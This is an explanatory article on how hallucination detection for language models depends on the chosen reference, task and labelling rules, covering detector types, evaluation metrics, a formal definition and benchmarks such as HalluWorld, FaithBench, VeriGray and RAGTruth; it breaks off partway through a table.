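# How the criteria for detecting AI hallucinations depend on task, medium, language and culture

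## What hallucination detectors do and the terms used to judge them

In work on language models, a hallucination is output that is fabricated or unsupported. A hallucination detector is a program that takes a model's output, sometimes along with other material, and labels or scores it for hallucination. Developers use detectors to compare models and to keep bad answers from reaching users. Both definitions are incomplete because output can only be unsupported relative to a particular document, image or body of facts, which someone has to choose.

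*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the verdict depends on the choice of reference, the source of truth for the check. A model receives a passage with the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. Another who works on open questions, where no passage is supplied, might accept the reply because it is true. They disagree because they use different references, so reading more closely would not settle the matter. The paper's formal account includes a reference, a view of it and a policy for conflicts. Together, these choices make up the criterion for a hallucination in a given setting.

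### Faithful, factual, intrinsic, extrinsic

Faithfulness means that an output agrees with the material in the model's input, and factuality means that it agrees with facts about the world. The Holmes reply is factual but unfaithful. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, includes an example that also shows the reverse. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" would be true but unfaithful, while "Mars" would be faithful but false.

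The distinction between faithfulness and factuality affects which statements are labelled as hallucinations. RAGTruth is a 2024 benchmark of summaries and answers that models wrote from supplied text. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that a true statement in RAGTruth can count as hallucinated if the supplied text does not support it. Older papers do not always separate the two terms. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that some authors treat the source document itself as the "fact", which makes the terms mean the same thing.

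Ji and colleagues also give the usual definitions of two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, as when a summary of an article about the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine adds that China has already started clinical trials. The claim about China may well be true and may even help a reader, but most researchers treat such additions with caution because nobody can verify them from the source.

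Later papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. Bang and colleagues reserve "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, because most requests now arrive with no source text. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date rather than hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. Agnimo and colleagues follow them and call any response intrinsic if the supplied context does not support it, which changes the line about China from an extrinsic hallucination to an intrinsic one. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, counts conflict with training data or with reality as extrinsic, which would seem to make the Tokyo answer a hallucination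 again. An "extrinsic hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret when a paper gives no definition, though the older sense from Ji and colleagues is the safer guess.

### How the word widened

The word "hallucination" had a favourable sense at first. In 2000 the computer vision researchers Baker and Kanade used it for the new pixels that a program adds when it sharpens a coarse image, according to the history in *Confidently Nonsensical?* by Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024). In a 2015 blog post, Andrej Karpathy applied it to a text-generating network that produced nonexistent web addresses.

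The technical use of "hallucination" for language began with machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the term for translations "completely untethered from the source material". *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives an example in which a system translated a German remark that only more rigorous controls can detect something into English that starts "blood alone moves the wheel of history". A reader can catch this error without looking up any facts, and one detector of the period didn't need facts either. It added a common word to the front of the source sentence, ran the translation again, and flagged the sentence if the new version had almost nothing in common with the old.

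Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied a finer standard to summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They counted a summary as hallucinated if the document didn't support some part of it, even if that part was true. For each of 500 BBC articles, three annotators checked five one-sentence summaries, four by different systems and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Even the journalists' summaries often included true details that were missing from the article. These rates come from systems that predate ChatGPT and are of little use for judging current models, but the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are still used. FaithBench, a 2025 benchmark of summaries by newer models, sorts unwanted hallucinations into these two types, as Belikova and Rykov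 (2026) report in *Mycelium*, a study of detection benchmarks.

Chatbots later began answering questions without a source document to be faithful to, so the meaning of "hallucination" widened to include any fluent but false statement about the world. The older senses stayed in use.

Surveys of the field keep finding that researchers don't use the term "hallucination" consistently. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that only 44 of 103 papers defined it, and they counted 31 different ways of framing it. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases and found no consistent usage. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) offers a logical synthesis of the schemes for text generated from data, but concludes that all current thinking on the subject has limitations. The latest audit, by Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations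 Have We Measured?*, covers 91 papers from five conferences. Only 35% of them define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues want that definition made strict, so that an answer of "I don't know" never counts. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination differs from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own papers had distinguished between them.

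Some of this disorder comes from the variety of tasks. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 studies in which people judged hallucinations. Of these, 31 concerned summaries, which are naturally checked against the source. Only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge. But in 11 papers the reviewers could not tell what the annotators had checked the outputs against, and the variety of tasks does not excuse that.

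### What goes into a detector and what comes out

Detectors differ in the unit they judge. Some give one verdict for a whole response, while others mark spans (stretches of text) or judge claims (single statements that someone could check separately). Belikova and Rykov observe that conversion between these units mostly works in one direction. A developer can combine marked spans into a verdict on the response, but cannot locate the error from that verdict alone.

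The most direct method is to estimate whether a source document supports the output. AlignScore, a model trained on pairs of texts, scores that support, while other detectors of this kind mark the unsupported words. These detectors can catch the wrong date for the Ebola vaccine, but they cannot detect errors in the document itself. On the Holmes reply, they would presumably give the same verdict as the summary researcher.

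When there is no document, a detector can search for evidence. Claim-by-claim checkers split a response into claims, search a collection such as Wikipedia for passages on each, and label each claim as supported or not. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model states that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels on alienation and surrealism. The claim about the prize is false, since Jon Fosse won it, but the claim about Murakami's themes is true. A checker that reports the share of supported claims would score this answer 50%, while Liu and colleagues would classify the whole output as a hallucination because one claim is false. The percentage also depends on how the response is split, so a program that divided the same sentence into four claims could give a different score.

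Another family of detectors compares repeated samples with each other and uses no outside evidence. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) assumes that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details will vary from one answer to the next. The detector samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how far they agree, so it needs no database or access to the model's internals. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Jon Fosse" and "the winner was Fosse" count as agreement, and then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.

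Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can miss an error that the model makes every time. Kim and colleagues isolated such errors by rewording each question up to 30 ways and keeping the questions that the model always got wrong without ever expressing doubt. Existing detection methods struggled with these errors, and rated answers that openly expressed uncertainty as more suspect. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 measures of a model's uncertainty, many of them based on repeated samples, and found that the link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Their three models were small and old (two versions of Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral), so the exact figures may not hold for current models. The problem does not depend on model size, though, because agreement shows that a model is consistent and is only indirect evidence that its answers are true.

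Some detectors use a language model's activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes as it produces each word. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to pick out the activation patterns that accompany hallucinated text. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes probes that learn from labelled answers and others that need no labels; its own method uses activations from throughout the network instead of one chosen layer. The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) label individual entities, such as names, as supported or hallucinated. Mathematical solutions contain no such entities, so the researchers scored each whole solution by its most suspicious token (a word or piece of a word). Probes need a model whose internals are open, and a probe fitted to one model often does not work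 well on another.

The last family is the LLM judge, a language model prompted with grading instructions. It can take a question, an answer and any reference the developer includes, and return a label, a score or an explanation. The prompt sets the criterion. Agnimo and colleagues used one judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, for several tests from HalluLens. On short factual questions, it compared each answer with a reference answer. On questions about things that do not exist, it checked only whether the tested model had rejected the false premise. A judge told to go by the passage alone should flag the Holmes reply, while one told to go by real-world truth should clear it. In practice the families mix, and many claim-by-claim checkers use an LLM judge for the final step.

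### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose that human annotators have labelled 1,000 answers and found 100 of them hallucinated. A detector then gives its own verdict on each.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.59, closer to the lower of the two. Precision and recall are also used to grade models, but with different meanings. In LongWiki, a part of HalluLens, precision is the share of claims in a model's answer that the evidence supports, and recall compares the number of supported claims with a quota of 32.

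Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when hallucinations are rare. The detector in the table gets 89%, which is less than the 90% a detector would get if it never flagged anything. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated answers flagged (80%) and the share of sound answers passed (90%). It is 85% for the detector in the table and 50% for the one that never flags.

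The base rate, the share of answers in a setting that are hallucinated, is 10% here. If it rose to 50% and the detector still caught 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 10% of sound answers, balanced accuracy would stay at 85%. Precision would rise from 47% to 89%, and F1 from 0.59 to 0.84, even though the detector had not improved.

Most detectors produce a score, and a developer picks a threshold above which an answer gets flagged. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly picked sound one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four possible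 pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly in use if the developer picks a poor threshold.

All these figures are calculated by treating the human labels as correct. Annotator agreement measures how often human labellers give the same labels, corrected for chance. A common version is Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If two people each call 10% of answers hallucinated, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 91% agreement yields a kappa of only 0.5. Of the 64 human evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed, 27 reported no agreement figure. Of the rest, 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and two low. The reviewers suspect that studies with poor agreement tend to leave the number out.

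Spans add another difficulty because two people can spot the same error and disagree about where it begins. Belikova and Rykov examined 6,280 pairs of differing annotations, each pair on the same English output. In 22% of the pairs, one annotator's marks lay inside the other's.

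## How a task sets the source of truth

The task usually determines which reference an output should be checked against, but Liu and colleagues complain that most definitions of hallucination leave that reference unstated. In December 2025 they proposed a framework for specifying it, which they revised in June 2026.

### The definition

The reference, W, consists of the possible states of some world, the possible histories of an interaction (instructions, dialogue, logs) and the rules about which states and histories can go together. In chess these would be the positions, the moves that led to them and the rules of the game. The view, V, is the part of the reference that the model can see. The conflict policy, P, says which source wins when two disagree. C(y) is the set of claims that a reader can find in the output y. The truth function T, which depends on W and P, takes the input x and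 a claim c and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The definition is then:

> y hallucinates relative to W and P if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims conflicts with the reference after the policy has settled any disagreement between sources. A long summary with one wrong date is therefore a hallucination. Claims of unknown status do not make an output a hallucination, however many it contains.

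The condition does not include the view. A model that answers from memory sees no part of the reference and can still contradict it. The view is more useful for working out why a model went wrong and what might help.

Liu and colleagues fill in the framework for four common tasks as follows.

| Task | Reference | View | Conflict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | The source document | The whole document | The document is the truth |
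| Open questions | Facts about the real world | Only the model's memory | The real world is the truth |
| Answering from retrieved documents | The whole document collection plus world knowledge | The retrieved documents and the model's memory | Documents override memory |
| Web agents | The current state of the web page | The page's code as the agent receives it | The page overrides the instructions |

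The reply about Sherlock Holmes claims that Holmes is fictional and that he has no real address. Under the summarization row, the reply is a hallucination because the second claim contradicts the passage about Baker Street. The first claim is unknown, since the passage doesn't mention whether Holmes is fictional. Under the row for open questions, both claims are true, so the reply is not a hallucination. Under the row for retrieved documents, it probably would be, since documents override memory there, although the reference also includes world knowledge. Summarization researchers have long argued over such cases.

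### False claims and unsupported claims

Liu and colleagues illustrate "unknown" with a question about the capital of Freedonia. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from the 1933 film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. The document contradicts the claims about the capital, so the reply is a hallucination. The population is unknown because the document gives no figure. If the model had given only the population, its reply would not have counted as a hallucination, even though it had plainly made the number up.

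Many benchmarks would flag that number because they count any claim that the reference doesn't support as a hallucination. The annotation guidelines of *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe images, classify "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the photo shows a generic tropical beach, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Outside coding, it requires a citation for each factual claim and counts the claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it.

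A benchmark can also count unverifiable claims separately. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) sorts 85,022 claims from groups of interacting models into 77,293 supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. The hallucination rate is 6.5%, or 9.1% if unverifiable claims are counted as hallucinations.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write out both rules for a question with a set of reference answers R:

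- **Unsupported rule:** flag the answer if it contains a claim c that R does not support (R ⊭ c).
- **False rule:** flag the answer if it contains a claim c that R contradicts (R ⊨ ¬c), or a specific factual claim, such as a name or date, that is untrue.

Suppose the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the reference answer is just "Jon Fosse". Both rules pass "Jon Fosse" and flag "Haruki Murakami" and "Jon Fosse, a Swedish writer". The unsupported rule also flags "Jon Fosse, a Norwegian writer" because his nationality isn't in the reference, while the false rule passes it because he is Norwegian.

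Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule matters. They gave 300 quiz-style questions to three small models and collected 900 answers. One person labelled all the answers under the "false" rule, and a second independently labelled 300 of them and mostly agreed (kappa 0.81). Seven LLM judges then labelled the answers with one rule or the other in the prompt.

The largest change came when GPT-5.4 judged the 300 answers by Mistral-7B. The human annotator had marked 153 of them as hallucinated. With the unsupported rule in its prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297, and its agreement with the annotator was close to chance (kappa 0.02). Kappa rose to 0.62 with the false rule. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on the same answers hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.71. Claude seems to have applied the stricter unsupported rule leniently, though the experiment can't show why.

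Although the prompt with the false rule was also more detailed, better instructions are unlikely to explain the improvement. In a control with GPT-5-mini, a more structured version of the unsupported-rule prompt did not detectably improve results, and a terse version of the false-rule prompt did no worse than the full one.

GPT-5.4 may have applied the rule in its prompt correctly when it flagged 297 answers, since the human labels followed a different rule. The references were also very short, so answers could easily add true details that the references didn't contain. With a full article as the reference, the two rules would presumably agree more often. Valjakka and colleagues accept that the unsupported rule is often the right one for summaries and for answers from supplied evidence. They object to quiz benchmarks that are presented as measures of truth but penalize correct answers for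 adding a detail.

### Worlds with known answers

References for real-world questions are always incomplete. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework in three kinds of small world where a program can check the answers.

Gridworlds are simulated rooms divided into squares, with objects, doors, fire and flooding. The simulator's record of the room is the source of truth. The benchmark has 839 questions over 33 levels. The researchers describe the same room as a list of objects, as a map drawn in text characters, or as both together with earlier observations. Some rooms contain notice boards that contradict what the model can see, and in those cases the observation takes precedence.

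The chess positions come from real puzzles, with 14 random moves added by default to make it harder for a model to answer from memorized games. A chess engine computes the correct answers to most of the questions, such as whether a pawn has a defender or how many pieces would lose all their defenders after two given moves. In one test, the researchers also supply a line of standard chess notation with two pieces swapped, to see whether the model relies on the notation instead of the board.

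The 529 terminal questions concern logs of an AI agent that carried out software tasks on a Linux computer. The state of the file system is the reference. The labels for these questions seem less reliable than the others because GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from the logs and file records, and also rated whether each question had a clear answer.

The table shows the share of wrong answers for five models available by May 2026. All except GPT-4o and Kimi K2.6 had extra reasoning time.

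| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

The gaps between models partly reflect differences in reasoning budget. In the terminal tests, models with extra reasoning could use about 16,000 tokens, while the others could use only 256.

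The best models rarely misread what was directly in front of them. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of such questions wrong, but 25.3% of those that required working out causes or what would happen next. Models also tended to rely on written text more than on their own observations. In one gridworld level, Claude Opus 4.6 without extra reasoning was wrong 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice board in the room and 28.4% without it. It is not obvious why an accurate board would increase errors.

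More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the causal gridworld questions from 20.1% to 25.2%, but lowered its overall error rate in chess from 33.3% to 24.7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning about future events gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps, though the chess result suggests that this depends on the world the questions are about.

In the terminal tests, most models did worst on questions about the limits of the evidence, where the right answer could be that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of these wrong, compared with 0.1% in the gridworlds. Answers to these questions are judged by whether the evidence supports them, even though the paper defines hallucination as a false claim. A definite answer could be true of the file system and still count as a hallucination because the model had no grounds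 for it.

HalluWorld may also count some errors that aren't hallucinations. Fan and colleagues treat faulty reasoning, such as "1+1=3", as a separate kind of failure. By that standard, miscounting the defenders two moves ahead in chess is a reasoning error, not a hallucination, and many of the causal errors would be excluded from the totals.

### Objections to the framework

Some researchers regard hallucination as mainly a problem of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues, for example, argued in 2025 that models guess because the usual grading gives no credit for "I don't know". Liu and colleagues reply that a well-calibrated web agent might report that it is unsure how to submit a form, but will still fail the task if it has missed the button. That is true, but it shows only that abstaining doesn't make a model more capable. The agent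 has asserted nothing false, so it has not hallucinated by Liu and colleagues' own definition.

Liu and colleagues also grant that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could hallucinate through overconfidence. This is hard to reconcile with their description of hallucination as inaccurate world modelling. The formal definition avoids the problem because it refers only to claims, not beliefs, which a detector usually cannot observe.

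Kim and colleagues favour a stricter definition, which labels how a model handles a question rather than the text of a single answer. If the model never gets the question right in any of their rewordings but expresses doubt at least once, they classify the error as uncertainty rather than hallucination, even if the original answer was flatly wrong. Two models could therefore give identical false answers and only one would be counted as hallucinating. This may help diagnose a model, but a detector that sees only an answer and a reference can't apply the test.

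Contrary to another objection, giving a model the right documents does not always stop it from inventing things. Liu and colleagues agree that retrieval, which widens the view in the framework's terms, helps a great deal when the reference consists of separate facts in documents. But a model can still misread what it retrieves, and some questions require inference, such as whether birds could fly if gravity doubled.

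Claude Opus 4.5 with web search was the strongest configuration that Fan and colleagues tested in early 2026, but it still hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. Sometimes a model cited a real and relevant source for a detail that the source did not contain. For example, one model claimed that the quiz benchmark SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although its designers required answers that do not change over time. The 30% figure counts unsupported claims as hallucinations even if they are true, so it would probably be lower if only false claims counted. However, most of the chess questions in HalluWorld show the whole board, so models have nothing to retrieve, and many still did badly on them.

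A more practical objection is that each task already has its own engineering solutions and doesn't need a shared definition. Liu and colleagues answer that a shared framework helps predict which solutions will carry over. Retrieval should help with factual questions, where the answers are in documents, but do little for an agent whose reference is the changing state of a web page. The framework also explains how a model could improve at faithful summaries while getting worse at facts. But their paper reports no experiment testing these predictions, and the HalluWorld results partly support the objection. Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to GPT-5.5 in the gridworlds but falls far behind it in chess, so progress in one world may be a poor guide to progress in another. The shared definition makes the results easier to compare, but that is far from enough to predict what will fix the hallucinations.

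### What the definition leaves open

Liu and colleagues concede that someone has to decide how to split an output into claims, and that hedged statements such as "it may have been Murakami" need their own rules. No complete reference exists for open questions, so a benchmark has to use a bounded, dated source such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. Its labels then measure consistency with the snapshot, which is not quite the same as truth. The policy for handling conflicts between sources can also be subjective. Liu and colleagues ask only that designers state the policy they use, and don't claim that every task has one correct policy.

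Liu and colleagues' definition also does not cover omissions. Kees van Deemter had criticized earlier classifications in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, and his own synthesis covered both omission and hallucination. A weather report that leaves out a storm warning may contain no false claim, so it would pass under their definition, even though it could do more harm than one with a wrong temperature.

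In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025) objects to the yes-or-no label because hallucinations differ in severity. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care. The same mistake about the patient's wife probably matters much less. A system that hallucinates more overall may therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations are serious. Liu and colleagues' definition does not include severity, though a benchmark could score it separately.

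Reiter would also count true statements that mislead. One basketball report said that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Under the framework, the report is a hallucination only if the list of claims includes the implied claim that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, not just the literal statements.

Contradictions raise a similar problem. A consultation summary might state both that the patient has no family history of bowel issues and that the patient's father had colon cancer. Reiter points out that one of these must be false even if nobody knows which. The truth function checks one claim at a time, so if the reference doesn't cover the family's health, both statements are unknown and the summary passes. To catch the error, the benchmark would also have to check the two statements together as a single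 claim.

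## Summaries and answers from documents: how much outside knowledge is allowed

A model's summary of a document, or its answer to a question about it, is normally checked against that document, which readers interpret using different background knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the story, he first put on a green jacket in 1963, at a younger age than anyone before him, and had earned six by 1986. A model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament, which is true. A golf fan would read this as a paraphrase, since the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. A reader who knows nothing about golf would find no support for it in the story and might call it a hallucination.

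Neither reader has made a mistake. Annotators usually have to flag whatever the document does not support, but their guidelines rarely specify how much of their own knowledge they may use. Ding and colleagues compared ten earlier benchmarks and credit only two with considering this kind of ambiguity. One is FaithBench, and the other used summaries from models that predate ChatGPT.

### Acceptable and unacceptable additions

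FaithBench (2024) collects summaries by ten models of the time and keeps the hard cases, on which popular detectors disagreed. Annotators marked suspect spans and labelled them unwanted, benign or questionable. Unwanted content is hallucination in the ordinary sense. Benign content is missing from the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or even welcome it. Questionable content is anything that people might reasonably classify differently.

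Annotator agreement was 0.748 on the clear cases but only 0.58 when the benign and questionable labels were included. Annotators agreed much less about which additions a reader would accept than about what was plainly wrong.

Even the best detectors had a balanced accuracy near 50% on FaithBench, about the same as guessing. Low scores were to be expected, because the benchmark was built from summaries that detectors disagreed about, and whenever two detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong. The scores don't show how the same detectors would do on ordinary summaries, and both the detectors and the models that wrote the summaries are now old.

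The effect on the ranking of models has held up better over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten models if only unwanted content counts as hallucination, but seventh if benign content counts too, presumably because it added more true background than some of the other models did. Whether that deserves a penalty depends partly on the instructions. Ding and colleagues, who reused FaithBench's set-up, print a prompt that told the models to use only the text of the passage. A developer who wants a model to follow that instruction would have good reason to count the benign additions.

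*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found a larger reversal when it compared summaries by people with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. Four automatic checkers split each summary into claims and scored how far the evidence supported them. On one of the datasets, SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for the general public, the human summaries averaged 0.689 and the five models scored between 0.724 and 0.752 when the paper was the only evidence. When the checkers could also search the web, the human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries.

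On the other four datasets, people led by about 0.06 even when the source was the only evidence. SciNews is probably an exception because people who write for a lay audience explain things. Its prompt invited explanations of technical terms, whereas the other four prompts forbade outside information. GPT-5.4 did all the checking, including of its own summaries, but that is unlikely to explain a result that favours people.

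### A separate label for outside knowledge

Ding and colleagues considered "benign" and "questionable" too vague for annotators to apply consistently, so they based the labels in their own benchmark, VeriGray, on evidence rather than on what a reader would welcome. Let D be the document, E outside knowledge about the world, and s a sentence of the summary, and let ⊨ mean "logically implies".

| Label | Condition | Example |
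|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D states every event, relation and state in s | A summary combines two facts that the article reports about a downed jet |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but D leaves part of s unstated | The article describes two championships awarded without bidding, and the summary points out that the latest was not the first |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D and E together ⊨ s | Six green jackets become six Masters wins |
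| Fabricated | D and E together ⊭ s, and D ⊭ ¬s | A golfer's two holes-in-one "tie the record", which was really for five in one day by all players |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The summary credits Conor McGregor with his opponent's eighth title defence |

Annotators followed a decision tree. They first applied the label No-Fact to sentences with no factual content, such as an offer to say more. For each remaining sentence, they checked whether the document supported it. If it did not, they searched the web for the missing knowledge, and they could choose Out-Dependent only if they supplied the URL of a reliable page. They marked a sentence Ambiguous when it had two plausible readings that led to different labels.

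By definition, any true statement about the world can be Out-Dependent, however irrelevant, so the label is not quite the same as "benign". If the summary had added that Nicklaus comes from Ohio, that would also be Out-Dependent, though few readers would need to know it. Ignoring whether an addition is helpful makes annotation more consistent, but a developer who wants to allow only useful background has to judge usefulness separately.

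The definitions also leave part of the original problem unsolved. E excludes knowledge of language, which the annotator may always use, so a golf fan could argue that "to wear a green jacket" is an idiom for winning the Masters, which would make the sentence Implicitly-Supported. Ding and colleagues also assume that D and E never contradict each other, so their scheme does not cover the reply that Sherlock Holmes has no real address.

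VeriGray reuses FaithBench's passages and many of its summaries, but not its labels, and adds summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Of its 2,044 sentences, 74% were faithful, about 15% were Fabricated or Contradicting, about 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous.

Around 6% of GPT-5's sentences were Fabricated or Contradicting, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. A strict annotator who also counted these as hallucinations would put GPT-5's rate at about 22%. The passages come from a collection of hard cases, so the rates for everyday documents are probably lower.

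Ding and colleagues also relabelled some of FaithBench's sentences and disagreed with the original labels. One passage describes a Booker Prize shortlist in the prize's 46th year, and the summary gives the year as 2014. All the FaithBench annotators accepted this as consistent, although the reader has to know when the prize began. The claim that the golfer "tied the record" was wrong, but of its four votes, one was for benign and two were for questionable. These are a few selected cases, so they don't give an error rate for FaithBench. They matter somewhat more because FaithJudge, a later LLM judge, uses FaithBench's annotations as examples in its prompt.

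On sentences with clear labels, the best detector was GPT-5 with access to retrieved web pages, at 83.6% balanced accuracy. Four smaller models trained specifically to detect hallucinations scored 53% to 66%. None of the prompted language models found many of the Out-Dependent sentences, which they mostly labelled as faithful. With the web pages, GPT-5 was more often right when it labelled a sentence Out-Dependent, but it did not find more of these sentences, even though the annotators had used the same pages. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models fill in missing information from memory without detecting that they have done so. If so, an LLM judge told to use only the document may still rely on outside knowledge, as the golf fan does.

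The label Explicitly-Supported was more useful in practice. GPT-5 with retrieval gave it to more than 60% of sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated. A developer could accept these sentences automatically and send the rest to a person for review.

### RAGTruth's four labels

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses by six models from 2023. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data, and summarized news. Annotators marked each hallucinated span as either conflicting with the source or baseless, meaning that the source gave no grounds for it. They also marked each span as evident or subtle.

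| | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The passage gives weeks 24 to 30 as best for ultrasound pictures, and the answer gives weeks 20 to 32 | A law covers "disparaging" trademarks, and the response has "disqualified" |
| Baseless | The data list takeout, and the description adds delivery | A recipe calls for onions, and the answer calls for cooked onions |

The second distinction, severity, looks unreliable in the published examples. In one, a customer review praises a restaurant's happy hour, and the model's description adds that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. The annotators classed this as subtle, although the added hours might lead a customer to arrive at the wrong time.

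In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues count even true additions to the source as hallucinations, since models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date. But they also flag hallucinated spans that may be true as "implicit_true". (Ding and colleagues list RAGTruth among the benchmarks that ignore outside knowledge, which seems unfair given this flag.) Annotators applied the flag to 13.5% of all hallucinated spans, including about 29% of those in answers to questions and 8% of those in news summaries. Decisions about outside knowledge therefore affect the question-answering results much more than the news-summary results, perhaps because everyday questions give a model more opportunity to add what it already knows.

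A second flag marks hallucinated spans that are due to blank fields. If the data on a restaurant have no entry for Wi-Fi, a model may write that the restaurant has none. RAGTruth counts this as a hallucination because it treats a blank as "unknown", but some developers may use blanks to mean "no". Counting these spans makes GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 look about equally prone to hallucination in the business descriptions, with 354 and 384 hallucinated spans respectively. Without them, GPT-4 had 145 and GPT-3.5 had 315.

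### Whether annotators apply the strict rule

Summarization benchmarks generally assume that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. But many collect only one verdict per summary, and an annotator who has found nine sentences supported may accept an unsupported tenth. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators do this.

They had five open-weight language models judge each sentence separately as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), then took both the minimum and the mean of each summary's scores. The minimum follows the strict rule, since a single 0 makes the summary 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence gets 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their verdicts should correlate better with the minimum. The table shows the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five judges.

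| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean | Judges for which the mean fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
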